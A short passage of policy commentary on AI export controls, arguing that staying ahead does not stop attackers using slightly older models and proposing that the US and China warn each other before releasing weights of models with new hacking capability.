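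In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, doubts that any level of control is right, because controls that are too loose let adversaries obtain the technology and ones that are too strict encourage other countries to develop their own. He concludes that the United States should focus on "running faster". That may preserve an American lead, but it does not protect a hospital from an attacker using a model that is six months behind.

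China has a reason to cooperate, because a model that can break into American hospitals can also break into Chinese ones. The two governments could start with something much smaller than a joint recall, such as agreeing to warn each other before a developer publishes the weights of a model with a new level of hacking skill. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August. A pause like that is more useful if software makers in every country can use the model in the meantime to find and fix flaws in their software.
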